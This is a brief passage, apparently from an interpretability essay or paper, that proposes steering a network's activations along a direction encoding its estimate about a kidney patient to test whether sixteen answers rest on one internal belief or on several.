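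The two kinds of evidence are easier to combine in the kidney study. The behaviour of the strongest models suggests that all sixteen answers about a patient depend on one estimate, so researchers know what to look for inside the network. They could find a direction that encodes the estimate, push the activations along it, and ask all sixteen questions again. If every answer shifts by about as much as the formula predicts, the network probably has a single state that works as its belief about that patient. If each of several directions shifts only a few of the answers, the network has several beliefs that usually match, rather than one.
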